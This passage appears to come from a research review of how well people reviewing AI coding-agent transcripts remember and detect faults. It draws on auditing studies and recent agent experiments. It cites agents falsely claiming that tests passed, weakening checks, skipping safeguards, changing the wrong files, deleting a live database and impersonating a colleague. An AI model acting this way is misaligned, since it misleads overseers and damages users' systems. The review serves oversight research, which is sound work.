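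Research on corrections gives some idea of the risk. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual experiment, in which people read 10 to 15 statements about an event as it unfolds. In one version, an early statement implies that carelessness caused a warehouse fire, and a later one corrects this. The false information still influences people's reasoning, sometimes even when they remember the correction and were warned that this can happen. Psychologists call this the continued-influence effect.

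People in the warehouse experiment read an explicit correction, but a log usually corrects a report much less clearly. The shop log, for example, contradicts "All tests pass" only because it contains no test command. The football experiments described earlier, in which people remembered a kick after seeing the ball fly away, also suggest that it is better to read the log before learning the outcome.

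There are also arguments for reading the report first. The developer then has a specific claim to check while the log is open, which makes a conflict easier to notice than it would be from memory. In the 1978 timing experiment, misinformation did the most harm when people received it just before the test. A developer who reads the log second has it freshest in mind when giving a verdict, unless they look at the report again while filling in the form.

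Whether reviewers should read the report or the log first may depend on how they use the report. A reviewer who treats it as a summary will probably look for log lines that fit it, while one who checks each claim will search for a test command and find none. Researchers could test this with the shop run by giving some reviewers the report first and others the log first, and asking half of each group to find the log entry that supports each claim. A few days later, they could ask all the reviewers whether they had seen a test command in the log. If searching matters more than order, both groups that searched should rarely remember one, even though all four groups had read that the tests passed.

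## What auditors remember from the files they review

Reviewing audit files is the closest professional parallel to reviewing an agent's transcript. A junior auditor tests part of a company's accounts and records the evidence and conclusions in files called working papers, which a more senior auditor reads and signs off. As with agent transcripts, the files are long, serious faults are rare, and the reviewer did not do the work they describe. Researchers have tested what these reviewers remember.

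*The Use of Audit Working Paper Review in Reducing the Risk* (Ballou, 1996) describes how much a reviewer has to judge at once. The reviewer has to check that the working papers are legible, the sums are right, and the conclusions are consistent with the rest of the audit. The reviewer also has to consider whether the client and the junior auditor are competent and truthful.

Ballou studied the mistake of accepting an innocent explanation for an odd figure when the accounts are wrong. Suppose a company's December sales are a third higher than expected because somebody invented sales. The manager tells the junior auditor that a promotion caused the rise, the junior writes this down, and the reviewer accepts it. A developer who wrongly accepts "All tests pass" makes much the same mistake. For accounting firms, the mistake can be expensive. Drawing on a 1991 list of court cases, Ballou counts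 16 verdicts against firms in 31 cases of alleged negligence, at a total cost of about $79 million.

### Confidence in evidence that was not there

In 1989, Moeckel and Plumlee tested whether auditors could recognise evidence from working papers they had reviewed. According to Ballou's summary, auditors were more confident both when they correctly recognised evidence they had seen and when they mistook their own inferences for evidence in the file. Moeckel and Plumlee concluded that auditors are often as confident when their recognition is inaccurate or incomplete as when it is accurate.

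Of the findings on professionals, this one is closest to the case of a reviewer who remembers seeing the tests run in the shop transcript. The auditors made source-monitoring errors, and their confidence was little help in spotting them. Ballou's summary gives no rate for these errors, so it supports the claim that professionals make them but can't be used to estimate how often.

Auditors' confidence is a poor guide to the accuracy of their judgements as well as their memories. In *Audit Judgment Confidence*, Pincus (1991) gave 114 auditors a case based on a real client, let them choose which information to look at, and asked whether the accounts gave a fair picture. The auditors' confidence was related to their experience and prior expectations, but not significantly to whether they were right. In *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005) found that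 reviewers were overconfident in their judgements about errors in working papers, and that senior auditors were no better calibrated than junior staff.

### What experience changes

Moeckel's *The Effect of Experience on Auditors Memory Errors* (1990) found that experienced and inexperienced auditors made different memory errors. Ballou reports that the more experienced auditors tended to alter what they remembered to fit what they already knew, as Bartlett's readers did. The less experienced ones more often failed to connect pieces of information they had received separately. If the same holds for people reviewing agent transcripts, a new developer might miss a conflict between two steps of a run, while a veteran might remember the run as more normal than it was.

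Rogers (1993), in *An Analysis of Confidence Levels and Retrieval of Procedures*, repeats a suggestion from Alba and Hasher's review that fits this pattern: auditors may fill gaps in their memory of a routine task with the usual steps, whether or not anyone carried them out. Her example was writing to a client's customers to ask what they owe. In the late 1930s, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the auditors of McKesson and Robbins had not taken this step or watched a count of the company's stock, and had relied on the company's own records.

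In Rogers's experiment, recall and confidence rose with experience. But she tested memory for the steps in a standard audit programme, not for what somebody had done at a particular client. Her results suggest that experienced auditors have a fuller script and trust their judgements more, but they don't show that these auditors add more false steps.

Experience also helps auditors remember unusual details. In *The Relationship between Knowledge Structure and Judgments for Experienced and Inexperienced Auditors*, Choo and Trotman (1991) had auditors read about a company that might be about to fail. Some details were typical of a failing company and others were not. After an unrelated task, experienced auditors recalled more of the atypical details than inexperienced auditors did, and about as many of the typical ones.

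Experienced auditors were also more likely to infer that other untypical details, which the description had not mentioned, were true. The researchers had asked for these inferences, but one could become a false memory if a reviewer later forgot where the idea came from. How much the auditors recalled was not directly related to their predictions of whether the company would fail, so better memory may not always lead to a better verdict.

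### When auditors look back

A false memory does less harm if the reviewer checks it. Sprinkle and Tubbs (1998) offer some reassurance in *The effects of audit risk and information importance on auditor memory*. Auditors reviewed the papers for two accounts. Twenty-four hours later, they judged whether particular items had been in the papers and rated how willing they would be to rely on their memory of each.

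The auditors remembered important items better than unimportant ones, and items from high-risk accounts better than those from low-risk ones. They were less willing to rely on memory when an item was important, but the account's risk did not affect this. They were also more likely to refer back to the papers when their memory was less accurate, especially for important items, so they had some sense of when to look again.

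That is compatible with the finding that auditors can be confident in false recognitions. Suppose a reviewer answers 20 questions about a run from memory and gets 16 right and four wrong. The reviewer then looks up two of the right answers and two of the wrong ones. Wrong answers are four times as likely to be checked, which is sensible, but the verdict still relies on two of them. Moeckel and Plumlee's results suggest that the unchecked errors would often be inferences the reviewer mistook for evidence.

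Reviewers must also recognise in time that a detail is important, or its importance won't help them remember it. An auditor usually knows in advance which accounts are risky, but someone reading a transcript may learn only hundreds of steps later that a line was important.

### Evidence from the wrong client

Auditors often work for several clients at once and record their evidence on the same standard forms. *An Examination of Memory Conjunction Errors in Multiple Client Audit Environments* (Lindberg and Maletta, 2003) found that practising auditors sometimes attributed evidence from one client to another. Psychologists call this a memory conjunction error. Bower's students made a similar mistake with their stories about doctors and dentists.

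The errors depended on how well the evidence fitted each of the two clients and on the risk at the client the auditor was trying to remember. Higher risk could make the errors worse, although Sprinkle and Tubbs had found that higher risk improved memory. Lindberg and Maletta consider the two findings compatible because the earlier work concerned a single client. They also suggest that misplaced evidence may affect auditors' estimates of how likely a client's accounts are to contain a serious error.

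Twenty runs of one task resemble each other far more than twenty companies do. A reviewer told that one run went badly may think hardest about that run and could still misremember a deletion from another run as part of it. Extra care with risky runs may therefore help reviewers remember what happened in them without stopping reviewers from mixing in details from other runs. Finishing the verdict on one run before opening the next would probably help, but the auditing studies did not test this.

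### Contradictions in different parts of the file

Reviewers need memory to notice that two entries conflict, even with the whole file in front of them. Moeckel (1991), in *Two factors affecting an auditor's ability to integrate audit evidence*, planted eight pairs of contradictory entries in a set of working papers. Auditors at four levels of experience reviewed the papers as a supervisor would. Some pairs were within one audit test and others were split across two, and only some pairs used the same wording in both entries. Moeckel counted a contradiction as found if the auditor wrote a note saying the evidence needed another look.

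Experienced auditors found significantly more of the contradictions, but they too missed more when the entries were far apart or worded differently. Moeckel had expected experience to reduce this effect. Both conditions are common in agent transcripts. An agent may call a database "customers_live" at step 40 and refer to it at step 300 only as "the old table", so a reviewer has to remember the first name and work out that the second refers to the same database.

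A reviewer's frame of mind seems to affect how well they connect such entries. In *Improving Auditors' Review of Inconsistent Audit Evidence*, Hammersley, Leiby and Nielsen (2026) compared a prevention focus, which emphasises avoiding mistakes and narrows attention, with a promotion focus, which broadens attention and encourages thinking about the whole. In two experiments, reviewers with a promotion focus identified more inconsistencies, did more to connect them to whether the evidence was sufficient, and were more likely to tell the manager in charge. An instruction to avoid errors at all costs could therefore hinder a reviewer whose main task is to connect distant steps in an agent transcript, though nobody seems to have tested either focus on transcripts.

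Auditors also have to remember to look for fraud while they carry out their planned tests. Austin (2023), in *Remembering fraud in the future*, found that they may pay too little attention to it during the tests, even when the risk of fraud is high. She encouraged some auditors to plan in detail when and how they would consider fraud. This increased their attention in cases where it would otherwise have been low, though the effect depended on how important they thought the task was. A reviewer of agent transcripts could make a similar plan, such as "When the agent saves a change, I will look for the test run before it."

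### Checklists, notes and summary memos

What auditors write down affects what they remember. *Auditors' memory for documented evidence* (Plumlee, Tuttle and Moeckel, 2002) compared auditors who documented evidence on a prepared checklist with auditors who wrote it out. Both groups were more likely to recognise evidence they had documented than evidence they had not. The checklist group finished faster and spent less time on the evidence, but still recognised more of it. The two groups' risk assessments did not differ. However, signs of fraud made up a larger share of what the auditors without a checklist wrote down.

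A checklist may help people remember the items on it but give them less reason to record anything else. This is a concern in agent-review tools, because an agent can misbehave in a way that no checklist item covers.

*Audit Documentation Methods* compares short summary memos with detailed working papers, which a 2004 American auditing standard had led firms to write more of. Auditors who wrote memos looked at the evidence more times, worked more efficiently and remembered the evidence better. Those who wrote detailed papers spent longer overall and were better at detecting one type of error. Recognising a possible pattern of fraud was associated both with looking at the evidence more times, as the memo writers did, and with spending more time, as the writers of detailed papers did.

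So the method that was better for memory was not better for every kind of detection. The study also measured the people who wrote the memos, and someone who only reads a memo doesn't benefit from going through the evidence to write it. *Auditors' memory of internal control information* (Kopp and Bierstaker, 2006) tested that difference. Some senior auditors completed a questionnaire about a company's internal controls (its safeguards against error and fraud), while others reviewed one that someone else had completed. Those who completed the questionnaire remembered significantly more about both strengths and weaknesses, and their risk assessments were similar to those of the firm's managers.

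Someone reviewing an agent is always at a disadvantage, because the agent did the work and wrote the report. Doing similar work beforehand may offset some of that disadvantage. In *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, Carrasco (2016) had accounting students either prepare or review audit work, then all review papers containing planted errors. Those who had first prepared work found more of the mechanical errors and gained most from having a high-ranking auditor present during the review.

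Carrasco was concerned about audit firms that send basic work to distant service centres, in some cases as much as a fifth of their core audit work. Junior auditors then get less practice at tasks they will later review. Developers who hand their coding to agents may lose practice in the same way, although the experiment measured the effect of one earlier task, not of years without practice.

### Whether a second reader corrects the first

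Auditors who prepare working papers tend to look for evidence that supports their conclusion. In 1993 Libby and Trotman examined whether review offsets this tendency. Reviewers evaluated the information behind a preparer's initial conclusion and later recalled it. Ballou reports that reviewers recalled more of the information that conflicted with the conclusion than of the information that agreed with it, and that they recalled information that conflicted with management's explanations better than preparers did.

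A second reader can therefore correct a one-sided memory, apparently because their job is to challenge a conclusion rather than reach one. But these reviewers had the underlying information. If an agent's second reviewer reads only the first reviewer's notes, they cannot recall a conflicting log entry that the notes leave out. The shop run is harder still, because its log has no conflicting entry.

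Recalling contrary evidence also doesn't guarantee a better decision. In Ballou's own experiment, reviewers with specialist knowledge of financial services assessed a working paper that compared a client's figures with expectations. One group had to write review notes, which reviewers usually use to tell a junior what to fix. A second group received a decision aid, a page of general guidance on evaluating such comparisons. A third group had both the task and the aid, and a fourth had neither.

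Writing notes increased the risk that reviewers would accept a wrong explanation, although it might have prompted them to argue against the paper's conclusion. The aid reduced the risk, and the two effects offset each other when reviewers both wrote notes and used the aid. Ballou suggests that writing notes took up attention that reviewers needed to think of other explanations, and that the aid freed some of it by organising the task. The effects were stronger among reviewers who were already more likely to accept a wrong explanation. Those reviewers worried more about the cost of extra checks and about matters such as whether the papers were properly documented.

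This result complicates the advice to take notes while reading a log. A developer who has to comment on every fault in a run may have less attention left for checking whether the agent's account is true. Recording the answer to one specific question, such as where the test command is, should take less attention, but Ballou did not test such notes.

Preparers can also tailor their workpapers to the reviewer. In *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, Tan and Trotman (2003) studied workpapers that put more emphasis on getting either the conclusion or the documentation right. Reviewers' expectations sometimes helped them find errors and sometimes hindered them, depending on how sensitive they were to such tailoring. An agent's report may have a similar slant if training rewarded reports that people like to read.

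### Where the comparison breaks down

Auditors know their clients, often from previous years, and can judge whether an explanation suits the business, whereas a person reviewing an agent may never have seen the project. Auditors can also question the junior who did the work. Reviewers can question an agent too, but its answer may be another unsupported account of the run. An auditor might confuse a few clients, but a team that tests agents can produce thousands of transcripts, so the auditing results may understate how often reviewers mix up runs.

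Reviewers of agents have one advantage over auditors because they can check a log of what the agent did. A working paper is the junior auditor's own account of the work, so it is more like an agent's commentary than an action log. If an auditor goes back to check whether the junior contacted the client's customers, the file may contain only the junior's statement that this was done. A developer can see from the log of the shop run whether the agent ran the tests.

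## How well people catch errors in agents' work

A log that shows whether an agent ran the tests helps only if the reviewer looks for the test run. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well programmers find errors in an agent's code when they can reopen everything they need. The study focused mainly on silent defects, which are errors that trigger no visible failure. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

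### Six tasks with a coding agent

The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions. The researchers controlled the agent's first attempt so that two functions were correct, two had a silent defect and two failed visibly.

Participants had to run automatic checks on each function and get a pass before handing it in. The checks detected visible failures, and a comment explained what was wrong, but they did not detect silent defects. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. They saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three.

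| What the function should do | Silent defect | People who fixed it | Average confidence (out of 5) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in each room | Also merges two classes when one starts just as the other ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves people out of the second class they attended | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading in the file, not the latest one | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
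| Put people on a waiting list once each | Keeps the first request in the file, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capital letters | Separates them again in the final sort | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Work out what each member owes | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Three-quarters of the people who saw the refund defect fixed it, but only one person in twelve fixed the class-times defect, a single extra character that turned "less than" into "less than or equal to". Dissanayake and colleagues had not noticed such a large difference in difficulty when they piloted the tasks.

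### Where checking stopped

Participants did more than the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases. The researchers went through the messages, test runs and edits in each case to see how far participants got in checking the code.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
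| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In the refund task, rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might not reveal the defect. A test with a cancelled charge is more specific, but it would miss the defect because the code handled cancellations correctly. Someone who entered a £40 charge and a £40 refund for the same member would see a balance of £40 instead of zero, but would still have to realise that this was wrong.

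In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a particular risk. One participant reported mostly copying the instructions to the agent and asking it to handle unusual cases. Another noticed that the supplied example didn't include the same tag with different capitalization, tested that case, and found the defect. Both would tell a manager that they had checked the code, so asking that question wouldn't reveal the difference.

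In the shop run, a developer could confirm that the second discount was gone, that the new test existed, and that the agent had saved the change, without learning that the agent never ran the tests. To check the claim that all tests pass, they would have to search for a test command or run the tests themselves.

Participants did better in the second round, when they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects (51%), compared with 10 of 36 (28%) in the first. They made extra checks in about 92% of cases in both rounds, but in the second round those checks more often produced evidence of the defect (57% of cases, up from 42%), and participants misread that evidence less often (one of 20 pieces, down from four of 15). Seeing their earlier results may have helped, and so may practice with this kind of task. The improvement in recognising and fixing defects was statistically reliable, but the improvement in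 producing evidence was not.

### Confidence, thoroughness and time

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement. For 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix (79%), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second). Eleven of the twelve people given the class-time task handed in faulty code, yet average confidence for that task was 4.08. Auditors' confidence was a similarly poor guide to their accuracy.

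People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they didn't. The sixteen participants who fixed only one of the two silent defects rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But participants used the scale differently from one another, so a team could compare a reviewer's rating with that reviewer's usual rating, but not with a colleague's.

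Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that reviewers should simply slow down. The refund task also had the shortest average time and the highest success rate. Extra time probably helps reviewers who know what to look for much more than those who rerun the same example.

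People also spent more of the task not typing when they fixed the defect (62%) than when they did not (43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that measured their heart rate and breathing, but measurements from neither device reliably predicted who would catch a defect.

### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other people, some of whom described failures that made them pay attention again. One had caught an AI system citing an article that did not exist, which reminded them to verify things. The researchers therefore examined whether a visible failure in one task helped people catch a silent defect in a later one.

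People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for how hard each task was. They suggest that the failure made people more careful and that a single correct task undid this. They call the result suggestive because only six people had the correct task in between.

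But fading alertness does not fully explain these numbers. If the effect of the failure had worn off, people should have gone back to their usual rate. They fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure, so 9.1% is far below their rate with no recent warning. Perhaps a correct result after a repaired failure made the agent seem especially trustworthy. The six people may also have been unusually weak at this, and one or two more successes would have changed the result considerably.

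### How developers check agents at work

Developers at work can choose to check much less than people in a laboratory. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of whom used agents every day. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. They put more effort into planning the task beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards.

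Several developers judged the work by its plan. One said he looked at the plan and the final result and did not care what the agent did in between. This assumes that the agent follows its plan, but in the coding sessions described earlier, agents abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps on average. Developers also relied on passing tests, because test results are quicker to read than code, though some recognised that this check is only as good as the tests.

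Developers coped with the amount of text by making spot checks. One looked for important files missing from an analysis. Another read through the function names and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. This developer then compared the work with the agent's reasoning and closing summary to check that it "did the right thing based on what it said". A check like this can reveal work that contradicts the agent's explanation, but is less likely to reveal a problem the explanation leaves out, such as the missing test run in the shop example.

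One developer, however, read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on him knowing how the code worked. Another, who often built prototypes, was happy to let the agent work unchecked when he only needed something to demonstrate. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to read, not as laziness.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews show what these developers said they did, but not how many errors they missed.

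Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, asked four software engineers in the Philippines to have an agent write a program that copied data between spreadsheets. They watched the engineers work, then tested what they remembered. All four paid close attention at the start, while trying to understand the task. Once the agent began writing and running code, two of them looked around the room, and a third made the remark that gave the paper its title. When the spreadsheet looked right, the engineers made no further changes to the code.

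The engineers then answered questions without looking back at the program. None could correctly say how many functions it had, and only two understood what the first function did. Catalan and colleagues conclude that people mostly took in the steps that led to the correct output. With only four participants, this conclusion is tentative. A reader who had studied the code carefully might also forget the number of functions, because people forget that sort of detail while remembering the meaning.

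Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. *SWE-chat* (2026), the paper on the collection of real sessions, reports that users typically caught errors only when they actively inspected the output, which the agents seldom prompted them to do. Claude Code, for example, stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. Developers are aware of the problem. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 named subtle bugs that pass review among their main concerns, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. Even so, 11 preferred to check in only at important milestones.

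### Is memory the cause?

Suppose the developer approves the shop run and later tells a colleague that the agent ran the tests. The developer may falsely remember seeing the test command, but may just as well have skipped the log, believed the agent's report, or failed to realise that opening a test file doesn't run it. These explanations predict different things, but none of the studies above measured false memory, so they can't show how often it causes a wrong verdict.

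| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer never read the detail | Recordings show that the relevant part of the log was never on the screen, and reviewers who do open it seldom make the error |
| The reviewer trusted the agent | Reviewers catch more errors in identical work when they believe that somebody less reliable produced it |
| The reviewer's attention flagged | Reviewers miss more errors late in a session, whichever runs come last, and fewer after a break |
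| Faults were rare | Reviewers miss the same fault more often when nearly all the other runs are correct |
| The reviewer lacked the skill | Reviewers miss the fault even when they have plenty of time and the relevant line in front of them |
| The reviewer's memory was wrong | Reviewers describe the step correctly just after reading it, later say that they saw something else in the log, and correct themselves when they reopen it |

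The simplest explanation for missed errors is that people didn't read the faulty part, and this probably accounts for many of them in everyday work. Several developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on plans, test results or spot checks instead of reading everything, although others went through every line. Catalan and colleagues saw engineers look away while the agent worked. It is less clear how much this explains the missed errors in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where people usually made some further check. The published eye-tracking results cover general measures, such as how many times a minute people's gaze settled, but don't show whether anyone looked at the faulty line.

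People often skip things because they trust the agent, so these two explanations are hard to separate. One of the four engineers explained his evaluation by saying "I trust Cline" (the agent). Trust can also affect people who do read, because someone who expects the code to be right may see an odd result and assume they have misunderstood the task. But one developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed sometimes reviewed an agent's code more strictly than a person's. In the experiment, heavy users of agents, who might be expected to trust them most, were no less thorough or successful than other participants.

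The evidence on attention is mixed. Engineers in the small study lost interest while the agent worked. Dissanayake and colleagues review research that found people monitor automation less closely when it is reliable, and they cite a 2026 study in which repeatedly verifying an agent's code contributed to fatigue. But participants in their own experiment did better in the second half of the session, although their physical arousal gradually fell. Tiredness therefore can't explain most of their errors, though it could matter far more to someone reviewing their thirtieth transcript of the day.

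The rarity of errors explains little of why participants missed them in this experiment, because the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of every six tasks. Participants also saw their results after the first round, and one said this made him suspect a trap. They still failed to fix nearly half of the silent defects in the second round. Reviewers who see dozens of good runs for every bad one have less reason to be suspicious, so they might miss more than these participants did. Participants' low success rate after a task the agent got right fits this, but it is based on only 11 cases.

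Lack of skill is the explanation with the best direct support. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, who rated their own skill, but the trend was statistically reliable. Lack of skill would also explain why some people misread evidence that they had produced themselves. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had released a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that they "looked legit". He presumably remembered the code well enough, but by his own account he couldn't judge Go code. Skill can't be the whole explanation, though, because even the advanced programmers failed to fix more than 40% of the defects.

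### Where memory could still play a part

To find a silent defect, participants had to compare the code with the requirements, and those who did not reopen the requirements relied on their memory of them. Someone who remembered only that the function should merge overlapping classes would see nothing wrong with code that also merged back-to-back classes. The refund defect, however, conflicts with the general meaning of its task, since a function that calculates what people owe should obviously subtract refunds.

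Nine of twelve people fixed the refunds and only one fixed the class times, which fits this pattern. But one extra character is also hard to see, and the researchers did not ask participants what they remembered of the requirements. Comparing people who reopened the requirements with people who did not, on the same task, would give better evidence. The researchers recorded when participants reopened them but do not report that comparison.

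An agent's transcript demands more of a reviewer's memory than a short function does, because evidence of an error can appear long before its consequences. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The error typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before the failure showed was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those runs, or about 60.

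Wang and colleagues did not test human readers, so their figures show only that transcripts often contain a clue to the error. In one run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who had skipped or forgotten the early steps would think the agent was waiting patiently for a colleague who had failed to answer.

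## Which kinds of misbehaviour reviewers are likely to miss

If reviewers rebuild a run in memory from its general meaning and from what usually happens, they should overlook faults that leave the run looking ordinary, such as the missing test in the shop example, and remember faults that make it look strange. Nobody seems to have tested this on people who review agents, but research on other readers is detailed enough to support separate predictions for different kinds of misbehaviour.

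### What agents do wrong

Developers' complaints give some idea of what goes wrong in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Some episodes belong to more than one category.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
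| Misunderstood the request | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% |

In about nine in ten episodes, the only harm to the developer was extra effort and lost trust, and only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. Complaints became less frequent over time, but violated instructions and misreporting made up a growing share of them. The figures cover only errors that a developer noticed, so they may leave out those that are hardest to remember or spot.

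A 2026 study used a language model to search 8,600 real coding transcripts, whether or not anyone had complained about them, for two kinds of misbehaviour: overstating success and weakening a check on the agent's own work. It found severe cases of each, meaning blatant or with serious consequences, in around 2% of sessions. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from one user, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that agents could break. At a rate of 2%, someone who reads ten runs a day would come across a severe case of each kind about once a week.

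### How long an error stays hidden

The first visible sign of an error can appear many steps after the error itself. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents, with a median length of 27 steps. In each run, annotators marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs contained the decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but the typical first sign came around step 16.

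In one case, an agent had to build a website inside a project folder. Its attempt to enter the folder at step 2 failed without an error message, and it built the whole site in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work. A reviewer reading the log in order sees about twenty ordinary steps, then has to connect that message to the command at step 2, which returned nothing.

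Agents notice some of their errors much sooner. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a collection called ReInBench from 1,259 runs in web browsers and desktop applications. The runs contained 1,403 errors, and the agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. In 553 of those cases the agent visibly recognised the mistake, most often about one step later. One agent typed the airport code "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of an airline's departure field, realised this, and reopened the airline's site.

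ReInBench records when the agent noticed an error, but a reviewer might have been able to notice it at a different time. The two sets of figures also cover different errors, because the short delays come from errors that agents corrected and the long ones come from runs that failed.

Reviewers may remember the errors that an agent fixed better than the ones still in the work. When an agent notices a mistake, the transcript shows a problem and then a repair, much like the obstacles that Bower's readers recalled well. A mistake the agent never notices may leave nothing comparable. Repaired errors are common enough for this to matter, since Zhao and colleagues found at least one in 71% of successful runs.

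### Six predictions

The table rates each prediction by how well research on people other than transcript reviewers supports it. "Strong" means that several experiments had consistent results. "Moderate" means that the evidence is mixed or that the experiments differed from transcript review in an important respect. "Speculative" means that the prediction follows from theory but no closely related experiment has tested it. Even the strong predictions are inferences when applied to people reviewing agent transcripts.

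| Misbehaviour | Expected effect on memory | Closest evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent skips a routine safeguard | Reviewers remember the usual step as if it had happened | Bower's readers recognised typical steps that their stories had left out, and auditors mistook inferences for evidence | Strong |
| The agent takes the right kind of action on the wrong target, or on too much | Reviewers remember the action but lose the name or number that makes it wrong | People lose exact wording before meaning, and auditors missed contradictions worded in different ways | Moderate |
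| The agent's report conflicts with the log | Reviewers remember the report's version | Hundreds of experiments on the misinformation effect | Strong |
| The work drifts gradually from the task | No step stands out, and reviewers forget the limits of the original request | None is close, though auditors missed contradictions between distant entries | Speculative |
| One of many similar runs contains a fault | Reviewers mix up details from different runs | Auditors attributed evidence to the wrong client | Moderate |
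| The agent does something flagrant and unusual | Reviewers remember it well if they read it | Bower's readers recalled interruptions better than routine steps | Moderate |

### Skipped safeguards

An agent can skip tests, backups, requests for permission or a colleague's review and still produce good work. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs with perfect outcome scores and found that 48 broke at least one procedural rule. Some of these rules concern little more than format, such as not writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, so the figure overstates how often agents skip a safeguard that matters. In other violations, the agent did a sum itself instead of using the required calculator. In one case it wrote "$248 + $259 = $507", which is correct, so a reader has no reason to look for the missing calculator call.

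Human memory can't be the only reason omissions go unnoticed. In the measurement of 8,600 transcripts, large language models also had difficulty detecting what an agent had failed to do, because confirming that something is missing requires checking the entire transcript.

The narrower prediction, about memory, is that reviewers will say they saw a step that the agent skipped. This should happen most with safeguards that agents nearly always carry out. If a team's agents run the tests in 99 runs out of 100, its reviewers have a very strong script for testing and may be especially likely to remember tests in the one run that skipped them. Reviewers should rarely have false memories of an uncommon safeguard, such as asking the shop's accountant to approve a price change, because it isn't part of the usual script. However, they may not think to look for it either.

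### The wrong target or scope

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, distinguish acting on the wrong object from doing more than the task requires. They gave coding agents 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old copy of some code, and worded each in 32 ways. Some instructions named the exact target, while others used phrases like "the old one" that could fit several objects. In runs where the agent acted, it changed something it shouldn't have 9.6% of the time when the target was clear and 75.1% of the time when the description was vaguest.

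Those rates come from deliberately vague instructions, so they don't apply to everyday work. It is more useful for reviewers to know that the agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake could spread to shared or live systems. They acted in 64.0% of those runs, compared with 65.5% when the possible damage was small, so a reviewer shouldn't expect an agent to hesitate before a dangerous command.

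Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. An agent was reportedly working on a task in a practice environment when it deleted the live database and its backups. Noticing this did not require a good memory, because customers lost their service. Other mistakes of this kind cause no immediate trouble. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), for example, agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks while still appearing to complete the work.

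In one run collected by Zhao and colleagues, an agent had to set up a shared folder at "/srv/shared". It misread an error message, decided that it lacked permission, and built the folder inside its own home directory, at "/root/srv/shared". It then checked the access rules, which were correct for the folder it had made. A reviewer who remembered only that the agent "set up a shared folder and checked its permissions" would have the gist right but could miss the error, because it is in the path.

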